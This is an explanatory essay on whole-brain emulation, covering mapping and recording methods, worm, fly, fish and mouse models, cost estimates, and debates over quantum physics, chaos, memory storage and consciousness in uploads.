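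Dehaene and Naccache expect critics to reply that none of this bears on subjective experience. They answer that the problem of experience will fade away once scientists explain in enough detail how conscious information is processed. This is a philosophical prediction that the Anthropic study doesn't test. They acknowledge that some people may conclude the opposite: if Claude has the kind of processing their theory describes and obviously experiences nothing, the theory is wrong about what consciousness is. The experiments can't decide between these two interpretations, because both accept the same facts about how Claude works.

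## Emulating a brain: what it requires and what has been done

A whole-brain emulation would have to reproduce the workings of a brain, which language models do not need to do to converse. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, set out the requirements in a 2008 roadmap, which is also the source of the distinction between simulation and emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress since then. It was the first review of the field on this scale in almost 20 years, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

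Zanichelli and colleagues explain the distinction using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If you ask it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there wasn't one.

### What counts as an emulation

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses. In most animals, when the combined signals are strong enough, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to the neurons it connects to. An emulation might reproduce only this signalling, or also the chemistry inside each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels of detail, ending with the quantum behaviour of molecules. Most of the specialists at their workshop expected a successful emulation to need a level between spiking neurons and cell chemistry.

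The 2025 review sets a minimum. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies the report, a minimal brain emulation has to meet five conditions:

- It includes nearly all of the brain's neurons.
- Its connections follow an accurate map of real synapses.
- It distinguishes between different types of neuron.
- Each neuron is at least a "point neuron", which adds up its inputs and fires but has no shape.
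- It keeps time finely enough to follow individual spikes, which last about a thousandth of a second.

The report counts 90% of the neurons as a whole brain. The website's definition requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The volume requirement matters because neurons are unevenly distributed. About 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the space and is best known for coordinating movement. The cerebral cortex, on which language and reasoning depend, has about 16 billion. A model could therefore leave out 8.6 billion cortical neurons, more than half of the cortex's total, and still have 90% of the brain's neurons.

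An emulation can meet the minimum without being accurate or able to learn, so a minimal emulation of a person might be unable to form new memories. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* uses a stricter standard that also includes the growth and loss of connections, the chemicals that alter how neurons respond, and a virtual body.

### Recording the neurons

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed scanning a brain, interpreting the scan, and running the resulting model. Zanichelli and colleagues would record the living brain first, because a scan alone doesn't show how its neurons behave.

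In the most common method, researchers genetically alter an animal so that its neurons glow when calcium enters them, as it does when they are active. A microscope then films the brain. This can capture very large numbers of neurons, but usually at only 1 to 30 pictures a second, and some neurons fire more than 200 times a second. Newer indicators respond directly to voltage and can detect single spikes, but researchers have used them on fewer neurons and for shorter periods. Electrodes time spikes very precisely but record from a few thousand neurons at most. As of 2025, nobody had recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling them apart.

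Even a perfect recording of neural activity might not be enough to show how strongly each neuron affects the others. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to C and always fire together, raising C's voltage by 10 units. Each might contribute 5 units, or A might contribute 9 and B 1. Both possibilities fit the recording, but they differ in how much C's voltage would rise if A fired alone. Researchers can settle the question with *optogenetics*, in which they add genes that make chosen neurons respond to light, and then use light to activate A by itself.

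### Mapping the wiring

To map the connections, researchers have to kill the animal. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the pictures and follows each neuron from slice to slice. People then proofread the result, because the software sometimes splits one neuron into two or joins two into one.

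Tracing becomes harder as brains get bigger. Suppose the slices are 40 nanometres thick and the software makes a mistake on a given fibre in one slice out of 100,000. A fibre that runs straight through half a millimetre of a fly's brain crosses 12,500 slices, and the software has about an 88% chance of following it without error. A one-centimetre fibre in a larger brain crosses 250,000 slices, and the chance falls to about 8%.

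Electron microscope images also show the shapes of cells but very few of their molecules. They give only limited evidence about whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, and they don't show which receptors it has. *Expansion microscopy* may help. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells to many times its original size, which lets them use an ordinary light microscope to see much finer detail, including coloured labels attached to particular proteins. With this method, they can also give each neuron its own combination of proteins, like a barcode, so software can match up the pieces of a broken fibre. Nobody had mapped a whole brain this way when the report came out.

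### Running the model

The simplest spiking neuron model in common use is the *leaky integrate-and-fire* model. At each step, the computer adds the neuron's inputs to its voltage and lets some of the voltage leak away. Suppose a tenth leaks away at each step and the neuron fires when its voltage reaches 10 units. If it receives 4 units per step, its voltage goes from 4 to 7.6 to 10.84, and it fires on the third step. If it receives only 0.9 units per step, its voltage never gets above 9, so it never fires.

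More detailed models divide a neuron into sections and calculate the flow of charged particles through each one. According to Schons, a model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable parameters, and researchers rarely have enough measurements to set them.

The model also needs a body and surroundings. When a fly turns, its eyes receive a different view, which changes what its brain does next. Nobody can check whether a brain model without a body would produce the animal's behaviour. Some neuroscientists have therefore proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a model passes if people can't tell its behaviour from the real animal's. Schons reports that no brain model has passed.

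### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring in 1986 after about 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 *gap junctions*, where current passes directly from one cell to another. Sceptics point out that no one has yet simulated the worm convincingly.

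One reason is that the wiring diagram leaves out most of what a modeller needs. It doesn't give the strength of each connection, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's neurons. Many of the worm's neurons vary their signals smoothly instead of spiking, and some release chemicals that carry signals beyond the synapses. In 2023 researchers used light to switch on neurons one at a time and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict.

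The worm is also hard to film because its nervous system bends and stretches as it crawls. One of the best sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the head, at 1.7 images per second, for 16 minutes per worm.

The volunteer project OpenWorm, which began in 2011, built a digital worm that makes basic crawling movements. Its neurons send signals to its muscles, but its body sends no sensory signals back. BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024, adds this feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards a simulated chemical much as a real worm does. But its makers adjusted the properties of its synapses until the network's activity resembled a real worm's. As the example of A, B and C shows, a network can match the activity and still have the wrong connection strengths.

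Another team trained neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity, using recordings from 284 worms. The predictions held up for about 20 seconds at best. They improved with more data, and the researchers estimated from the rate of improvement that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

The long failure to emulate the worm is weaker evidence against emulation than it looks, because for most of the time since 1986 nobody could film many of the worm's neurons at once, and researchers did not use optogenetics in worms until 2005. But the failure refutes the idea that a wiring diagram is enough by itself.

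### Zebrafish and fruit flies

A week-old zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so its brain activity is easier to film than any other vertebrate's. Researchers have recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons at once, for two hours, while the fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They could take only about one picture a second and had to hold the fish's head still. A team has also imaged a whole larval brain in enough detail to show its synapses, but people were still proofreading the map made from those images when the report was published.

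Models of the fish so far cover only part of what it does. One uses the wiring of about 3,000 brainstem neurons that help hold the eyes in position. Although the wiring came from a single fish, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in 20 other fish would respond to eye position. Another model, simZFish, connects a simplified visual circuit to a virtual body. Researchers also put the circuit into a swimming robot, which held its place in moving water by sight alone.

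In 2024, the FlyWire project published a complete map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading the map took 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each one is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. When it spikes, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to by

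number of synapses × W

where W is the same for every synapse in the brain. Whether the voltage rises or falls depends on which chemical the sending neuron appears to use. If one neuron has 20 synapses onto a target and excites it, while another has 5 and inhibits it, a spike from each gives a combined push of 15W. Shiu and colleagues had only W left to choose. They set it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

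They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to tastes or to touches on the antennae, and what would happen if they silenced or activated particular neurons. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming. One new prediction was that a little-understood group of taste neurons discourages feeding.

This is the best evidence so far that a wiring map can predict behaviour. The model is crude, with no gap junctions and with neurons that stay silent until stimulated. It still gets a great deal right, and since W was the only number to adjust, most of that success must come from the map. But the 91% refers to two circuits that biologists already understood well, and one study has identified more than 100 distinct behaviours in flies. It is also unclear whether the model counts as an emulation. It contains about 91% of the fly's neurons,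 which meets the report's definition of a whole brain but not the website's, and all of them have the same electrical properties. Shiu also co-wrote the report and owns shares in Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation.

A second model covers 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. Researchers fixed its connections to match the map, then used machine learning to find the missing connection strengths, training the model to detect motion in clips from an animated film. They didn't train it on recordings of neurons, but its simulated neurons developed many of the properties biologists had measured in real ones, such as responding to movement in one direction. When the researchers scrambled the connections or their signs, the model did much worse.

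Other teams have built virtual flies. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments, and it walks, grooms itself and follows scent trails. A 2025 model from another team also flies, making rapid turns like those of a real fly. Both look much more like living animals than Shiu's model does, but that doesn't show how closely they copy a fly's brain. An artificial neural network trained to imitate recorded movements controls the flying model. The network isn't based on the wiring of a fly's brain, so by the report's definitions the model is a simulation. In 2024 NeuroMechFly's makers connected it to the model of the visual system, which it used to follow another fly, but other programs still moved its legs.

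### Mice and people

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The MICrONS project filmed the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex, then mapped the cubic millimetre of tissue containing them, which has some 523 million synapses. That tissue is about 0.2% of the brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the map. Other researchers have recorded up to a million mouse neurons at once, at two images a second. They can't film much deeper than 1.5 millimetres because brain tissue scatters light.

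In 2020 a team at the Allen Institute modelled a small column of mouse visual cortex, with 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They estimated the connections from many separate experiments and adjusted them until the firing rates matched recordings. By comparing versions of the model, they made predictions about the cortex's wiring, some of which other scientists later confirmed. Anton Arkhipov, who also co-wrote the report, has led this work.

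Researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, taken from a patient during epilepsy surgery. The sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully proofread 104 of them in the original release. Recordings of individual human neurons cover at most about a thousand of the brain's 86 billion.

Computers have nevertheless run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Jianfeng Feng of Fudan University in Shanghai and his colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, the chips used for most AI. The model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. The team used scans of Feng's own brain to decide how densely to pack the neurons and how strongly to connect regions, then adjusted the model until it reproduced patterns of blood flow in his brain. But each point in the scans was a cube three millimetres wide, and the individual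 connections in the model were largely random, so it isn't an emulation of Feng's brain.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Whole nervous system, in about ten worms | About 50% | Crawling; zigzagging towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Brain photographed, proofreading unfinished | About 80% | Holding the eyes steady; holding position in a current |
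| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain, one female and one male | About 1% | Responses in feeding, grooming and motion vision |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | 1–2% | Responses in part of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% | Close to 0% | Some reflex activity; patterns of blood flow |

No animal in the table has both an excellent map and many recordings of individual cells. The fly has the map but few recordings, and the fish has the reverse. The fish may be the first to have both, because the researchers who filmed those 70,000 neurons also kept the brain and are mapping it.

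### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

People have been overconfident about emulation in both directions. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, began the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build a digital copy of a rodent's brain. In 2009 he told a conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which Markram led. It took over some of Blue Brain's goals and had a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade.

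By 2015 Blue Brain had published a model of 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. Its largest recent model, published in 2024, has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. If a rat has about three times as many neurons as a mouse, the 2024 model has 2% of the neurons in a rat's brain.

Nobody had mapped the wiring of a rat's cortex, so the project's researchers had to construct a plausible version. They took the shapes of a sample of real neurons, made many copies, and placed them at realistic densities. They connected neurons wherever the fibres came close together, then removed connections until the totals matched measurements. The model reproduced several laboratory results, including the cortex's response to a twitch of the whiskers. But the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that its connections were realistic only in a statistical sense. They matched the measured totals but didn't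 reproduce the wiring of any real rat. Such a model may help to explain how cortex works in general, but it can't contain what a particular rat has learned.

In 2014, soon after the Human Brain Project began, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management. After an outside review, the project got new leaders and turned mainly to building tools for other researchers. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and shared computing services, but it had not emulated a human or mouse brain.

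Schons says that several of Blue Brain's goals "proved harder to reach than expected". This understates the failure, since Markram's ten-year forecast ran out in 2019 with nothing close to a simulated human brain. Herbert Simon's ten-year forecast about chess had failed too. But Blue Brain had supercomputers long before anyone had the measurements it needed, so its failure is little evidence about what researchers could do with those measurements.

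### From fly to mouse to human

The project's three-page summary, also called *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), reaches the same conclusion about the whole field: "The main barrier to better brain emulation models is not hardware or algorithms." Researchers need more and better experimental data. For his model, for example, Feng had enough computing power to run 86 billion neurons but very little information about how the neurons in his own brain were connected.

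Data is much harder to collect from larger brains. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, each side of a cubic millimetre is 100,000 points long, so the cube contains 10¹⁵ points. At two bytes per point, the images fill 2,000 terabytes, about as much as 2,000 ordinary laptops can hold.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume (mm³) | 0.04 | 450 | 1.2 million |
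| Images (terabytes) | 80 | 900,000 | 2.4 billion |
| Images per neuron (gigabytes) | 0.6 | 13 | 28 |
| Memory to run the model (terabytes) | 0.002–0.004 | 1–2 | 1,300–2,600 |

A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain, but more than 10,000 times the volume to photograph, because its neurons are larger and have longer fibres. A human brain has 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 2,700 times the volume. Compression can shrink the images, by as much as 128 times in one test, but it doesn't reduce the volume that has to be photographed.

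The last row assumes 15 to 30 kilobytes for each neuron and its synapses. On that assumption, a laptop could run a fly's brain, and seven or eight of the largest current AI chips could hold a mouse's. A human brain would need up to about 9,000 of these chips, and moving signals between them would slow it down, as it did for Feng. Estimates of the necessary speed are less certain. For a mouse, the report gives about 10¹⁴ calculations a second and the website 50 to 100 times as many. The website's figure for a human is about 10¹⁹. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ for simple spiking neurons and 10²² for neurons with detailed electrical behaviour. The fastest supercomputers now exceed the lower of these two estimates.

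The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm in the 1980s to $214 for the fly and about $100 for the zebrafish. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated in 2023 that photographing a mouse's brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading the resulting map another $7–21 billion. The photography would take 20 electron microscopes about five years.

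Better software could change these figures. Schons calculates that a recent result from Google implies proofreading 84 times faster than the Wellcome estimate assumed, and the project's summary projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $70 million and a human brain $86 billion. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The lower prices are projections, and nobody has yet mapped a mammal's brain at close to those prices.

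A map is only part of an emulation. The summary estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and it suggests that this could happen within the decade. It estimates at least $1 billion for a mouse and at least $10 billion for a human, with work on that scale starting in about a decade at the earliest. The summary is partly an appeal to funders, which is a reason to treat its dates and costs as optimistic.

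### Where extrapolation begins

Most of the measurements still missing for a fly or a young fish are of kinds that researchers can already make, at least for some neurons and for short periods. Researchers also don't need to test every pair of neurons for an effect of one on the other, because only about 0.01% of a fly's roughly 20 billion pairs, or some two million, share a synapse. An insect emulation therefore looks like a hard engineering project whose main steps have each worked on a smaller scale. It could still fail if chemical signals outside the synapses matter as much in insects as they do in the worm.

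Recording all the neurons in a mouse brain would require a new method. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every five years. At that rate, going from one million to the mouse's 70 million would take about 30 years, and scattered light may stop the trend long before then. Schons thinks that recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever.

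He and his colleagues propose a way round this. Researchers would film many small pieces of brain, map the same pieces in detail, and train a program to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. They could then apply the program to a brain they had mapped but never filmed. A 2021 study of mouse cortex provides some encouraging evidence, as it found that the size of a synapse predicts its strength. But Schons calls the larger idea speculative and unproven, and says nobody knows how much data it would take.

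Emulating a human brain would depend almost entirely on this kind of inference. Researchers can't genetically alter people to make their neurons glow, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record a whole human brain at the level of single neurons. The program would have to learn mostly from animals, and what it learned might not apply to humans. One study found that neurons in a macaque's cortex receive a fifth to a half as many synapses as those in a mouse's. Even if the inference worked, a human emulation might need molecular detail that no scan preserves.

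## Whether physics or biology forbids uploading a human mind

Nobody has the data to emulate a human brain, but better microscopes might one day supply it. Some critics think even perfect microscopes wouldn't be enough, because brains may use physics no computer can reproduce or depend on quantities no computer can store exactly. Others point to chaos, or to the possibility that memories are stored in molecules too small to scan. Some of these obstacles, if real, would make uploading impossible in principle, while others would only make it harder.

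### Quantum processes in neurons

Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem fails to show that the mind does something uncomputable. But he also proposed a place in the brain where this might happen, and the argument's failure doesn't rule that proposal out.

In quantum physics, a particle can be in a *superposition*, a combination of different states, such as being here and being there. When somebody measures it, only one of these turns up. Physicists disagree about why, and Penrose thinks the cause is gravity. A mass in two places would curve space and time in two ways at once, which he considers unstable. He expects the superposition to collapse by itself after a time of about

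t = ħ ÷ E

where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The more mass in the superposition, the sooner it collapses.

Penrose and Stuart Hameroff suggested that these collapses happen in *microtubules*, hollow protein cylinders that act as scaffolding inside cells, and produce consciousness. They call the theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. McQueen (2023) explains in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* that Penrose and Hameroff first set t at 25 thousandths of a second, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second. They calculated that about 20 billion molecules of tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, would then have to be in superposition together, spread over some 20,000 neurons.

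A superposition seems unlikely to last as long as a neural process in a warm, wet brain, because anything nearby that reacts differently to its two states will destroy it, a process called *decoherence*. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly this happens. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If the neuron were both firing and not firing, each ion would be both inside and outside, and one collision with a neighbouring particle would end the superposition. A single ion's superposition might last 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the first collision comes a million times sooner, after 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he estimated 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neural processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer than either estimate.

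Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Tegmark had analysed a theory nobody held. He had modelled a pulse of electric charge in two places at least 24 nanometres apart. Orch OR requires atomic nuclei to shift only by about their own width, roughly ten million times less. With this and other changes, they calculated that superpositions would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They reached a tenth of a second only by also assuming that the water around microtubules is highly ordered and that the cell's interior sometimes turns to gel. They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, but *Quantum Models of Mind* finds a mistake in this objection.

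In newer versions of the theory, superpositions don't have to last as long. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes one in which collapses occur ten million times a second, so a superposition has to survive for only 10⁻⁷ seconds. In a model by Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, superpositions can last about 10⁻⁶ seconds. But faster collapse requires more mass, and collapse within 10⁻⁷ seconds requires 10¹⁵ tubulin molecules, or about one in every 10,000 in the brain. The theory's supporters must also explain how such rapid events add up to thoughts that take tenths of a second. They suggest that slightly different microtubule vibrations combine to produce slower beats, as two nearly identical musical notes do.

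There is some evidence that microtubules matter to consciousness. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took longer to pass out under an anaesthetic gas. Wiest, a member of the team, argues in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025) that results like this favour a quantum theory. The results do suggest that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules. But a drug that alters a cell's scaffolding could change how neurons behave in many ordinary ways, so the rat experiment doesn't show that anything quantum is involved. Ma and Wang note that most of the evidence for quantum effects in microtubules comes from outside living brains.

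Physicists have also tested the idea that gravity causes collapse. Lajos Diósi arrived at much the same formula as Penrose, but also wrote equations for how collapse happens. In his equations, collapse jostles particles, which makes charged particles give off faint radiation. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, searched for this radiation in a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and ruled out the simplest version of the theory.

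*Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Diósi and several others who worked on the experiment, corrects the widespread belief that this result refuted Penrose. The theory spreads each particle's mass over a length, R₀, and the radiation it predicts falls with the cube of that length. The simplest version sets R₀ to the distance over which a nucleus in the detector's germanium crystal is naturally spread out, about 5 trillionths of a metre. The experiment showed that R₀ must be at least 54 trillionths, so this version predicts more than a thousand times as much radiation as the data allow. XENONnT, a detector built to look for dark matter, has since raised the minimum to 450 trillionths. But these limits apply only to Diósi's equations. Penrose's formula doesn't predict any radiation, and nobody has tested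 it directly. McQueen adds that Penrose and Hameroff never held the version that the experiment refuted. He also notes that Penrose's own account of collapse still lacks exact mathematics, which makes it hard to test.

Much of this dispute matters less for uploading than it seems to. A digital computer can calculate what ordinary quantum mechanics predicts, though the time needed may grow exponentially, and a quantum computer could do it faster. If neurons turned out to be quantum computers, emulating them would be much harder but still possible in principle. Quantum physics would rule out emulating them on a digital or quantum computer only if Penrose were right that collapse is uncomputable. Even then, engineers might build a machine that used the same physics. The main reason given for thinking that collapse is uncomputable is the argument from Gödel.

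The no-cloning theorem, proved in 1982, rules out making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's memories depended on such states, no scan could duplicate them. But memories probably don't depend on them, because people remember things for decades, and even the most generous of these estimates has a superposition in the brain lasting for about a tenth of a second.

### Continuous quantities and noise

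A digital emulation of a brain might work even if it leaves something out. Voltages and chemical concentrations in a neuron vary smoothly, whereas a digital computer stores each number to a limited number of digits. But Turing argued, when discussing the analogue calculator, that small errors needn't make a noticeable difference, and physics gives a reason to expect the same in brains.

Everything warm jitters. The typical size of the jitter in a cell's voltage is

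√(kT ÷ C)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and C is the cell's capacitance, or capacity to store charge. For a cell with a capacitance of 100 picofarads at body temperature, this comes to about 6.5 millionths of a volt. Firing changes the voltage by about a tenth of a volt, which is some 15,000 times as much. Fourteen binary digits can distinguish 16,384 levels, so any further digits would mostly record the jitter at that instant. Real neurons are noisier still, because the channels in their membranes open and close partly at random.

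In MIRI's *Randal A Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), the neuroscientist Randal Koene similarly assumes that a satisfactory emulation won't need infinite precision. No method, analogue or digital, can copy anything that exactly, but digital audio still captures what people want from a recording. A brain that needed infinite precision would have trouble working at all, because its own heat would constantly change the tiny details it depended on.

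A more general argument comes from the physics of black holes. According to Bekenstein (2008), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, a system's size and energy alone set a maximum for the information it can hold. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) gives the formula in the units of entropy. In bits, it becomes

information ≤ 2πRE ÷ (ħc ln 2)

where R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, E is its total energy, including the energy equivalent of its mass, and c is the speed of light. A brain weighing 1.5 kilograms, with a volume of 1,200 cubic centimetres, would fit into a sphere of radius 6.6 centimetres if somebody moulded it into a ball. Since E = mc², the limit is

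2π × 0.066 × 1.5 × (3 × 10⁸) ÷ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ × 0.69) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁴² bits

Bekenstein examines several supposed counterexamples and explains why each fails, but the bound is theoretical and nobody has measured it. If it is correct, a brain contains a finite amount of information, so continuous quantities don't make uploading impossible in principle.

The bound doesn't show that emulation is feasible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a human brain would need roughly 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory, and the higher figure is about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ bits. The bound is a hundred trillion trillion times larger, more than any conceivable computer could store. It is that large because it applies to anything with a brain's size and mass, and black holes are the objects known to reach it. Whether an emulation is practical depends on how much of the possible information matters to thinking.

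### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose an emulation begins with an error of one part in a trillion, and the error doubles every hundredth of a second. After 40 doublings, or less than half a second, the error is as large as the quantity itself. Making the starting measurements a thousand times more precise would delay this by only ten doublings, or a tenth of a second. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) point out in *Whole Brain Emulation* that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a whole brain very probably does too.

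This means that an emulation of a woman called Anna could not reliably predict what Anna would have said next Thursday, but it doesn't have to. If someone could start Anna's brain twice from the same state, thermal noise would make the two runs diverge, and both would still be Anna's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original under the same noise and chaos. They suggest this might be achievable if the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

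Testers could still check an emulation against averages, which answers the objection that its makers could blame any odd behavior on chaos. Suppose Anna chooses coffee over tea on 80% of mornings. Over 100 mornings, her emulation should choose coffee about 80 times, usually within eight either way by chance. An emulation that chose it 50 times would be faulty, although no single choice of tea would prove it. Anna also remembers her sister's name despite years of noise in her neurons, so chaos wouldn't adequately explain why an emulation had forgotten it.

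### How much detail a memory needs

An upload has to keep what the person has learned, so a scan must record whatever stores memories. Scanning a preserved brain would be useless if memories existed only as continuing electrical activity, but long-term memories seem to survive when that activity stops. *Structural brain preservation* describes operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. After rewarming, patients keep their long-term memories and personalities. Roundworms also still showed a learned behaviour after being frozen and revived, although *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* says that nobody has independently repeated the experiment.

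Long-term memories probably lie in some stable structure, but researchers don't agree on which. Many synapses sit on tiny bumps called dendritic spines. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) describe how spines on some neurons disappear in the cold and reappear in the same places after rewarming. If memories can survive this, the spines themselves may not be the only record.

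In late 2024 Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed specialists in the physical basis of memory and people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. They received 312 replies, about 230 of them complete. About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, rather than in molecular details. But when asked what a scan would have to capture, a majority thought it would need the types and locations of individual molecules in at least some cases.

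These answers are compatible. The strength of a synapse depends partly on how many receptor molecules it has, so a scan might have to detect molecules to measure it.

Respondents were less sure that a scan would be enough. About 46% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a complete static record of a brain and its molecules, while 32% disagreed. The median estimate was a 41% chance that a brain preserved perfectly with chemicals and cold would keep enough information to decode at least some memories. That median is misleading because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

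The median estimate was a 40% chance that such a brain could yield an emulation with the animal's memories if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species. The estimate was 62% if they had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells. The lower figure is more relevant to people, since researchers don't expect ever to record every neuron in a human brain individually.

The survey also asked when somebody would first emulate a brain of each kind. These are the median answers:

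| Animal | 10% confident by | 50% confident by | 90% confident by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These are opinions, and they may be unrepresentative because only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group responded. One of the survey's organisers also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports research on preserving people after death. But invitees were told only that the survey was about memory, so their views on emulation probably didn't affect whether they responded.

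If emulating a brain required molecular detail, it would be harder but not impossible in principle. A human brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, and describing them at 100 bits each would take about 10¹⁶ bits. Recording the amounts of 100 different molecules at each synapse, at ten bits per amount, would add about 10¹⁷ bits. Storing that data would be easier than collecting it, because current methods can label only about twenty kinds of protein in one piece of tissue. The need for molecular detail would make emulation impossible in principle only if memories depended on exact quantum states. About 5% of respondents thought that reading a memory would require quantum-level measurements.

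A scan also leaves out how the brain changes. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, sleep and hormones, and an emulation needs the rules for these changes as well as the brain's starting state. If the rules were slightly wrong, an upload might start as a recognisable copy of Anna but gradually become moodier or more forgetful than she would have been. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, who maps brain wiring at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that scientists don't agree on what would be "good enough".

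### Would the emulation be conscious?

If engineers solved all these problems, and Anna's emulation talked and remembered as she does, that would settle the performance claim. Sandberg and Bostrom call an emulation that also produces the experiences of a mind a *mind emulation*, and they deliberately left open whether one is possible. John Searle thought that copying the pattern of a brain's activity, in a computer or in water pipes, would not copy the brain's power to produce a mind.

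David Chalmers gave the best-known argument on the other side in a 1995 essay, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Imagine that surgeons replace Anna's neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip responds to incoming signals exactly as the old neuron would have, so the rest of her brain works as before and her behaviour doesn't change. Eventually her whole brain is silicon. If silicon can't support experience, her experience must have vanished along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

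If a person's consciousness vanished suddenly as her neurons were replaced one by one, replacing a single neuron out of 86 billion would make the difference between full consciousness and none. If it faded gradually, halfway through the process she might see a faint pink where she once saw bright red. Yet she would sincerely say that the red was as bright as ever, because her behaviour would not have changed. Chalmers found it hard to believe that a clear-headed person could be so wrong about her own experience. He concluded that her experience would probably remain the same throughout.

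In a second case, Chalmers imagined that surgeons leave part of Anna's visual brain in place, install a silicon duplicate beside it, and give her a switch between the two. If the duplicate produced different experiences, flipping the switch might make a red apple look blue to her. But she would notice nothing, since both circuits send the same signals to the rest of her brain. Chalmers thought it very implausible that her experience could change so dramatically without her noticing.

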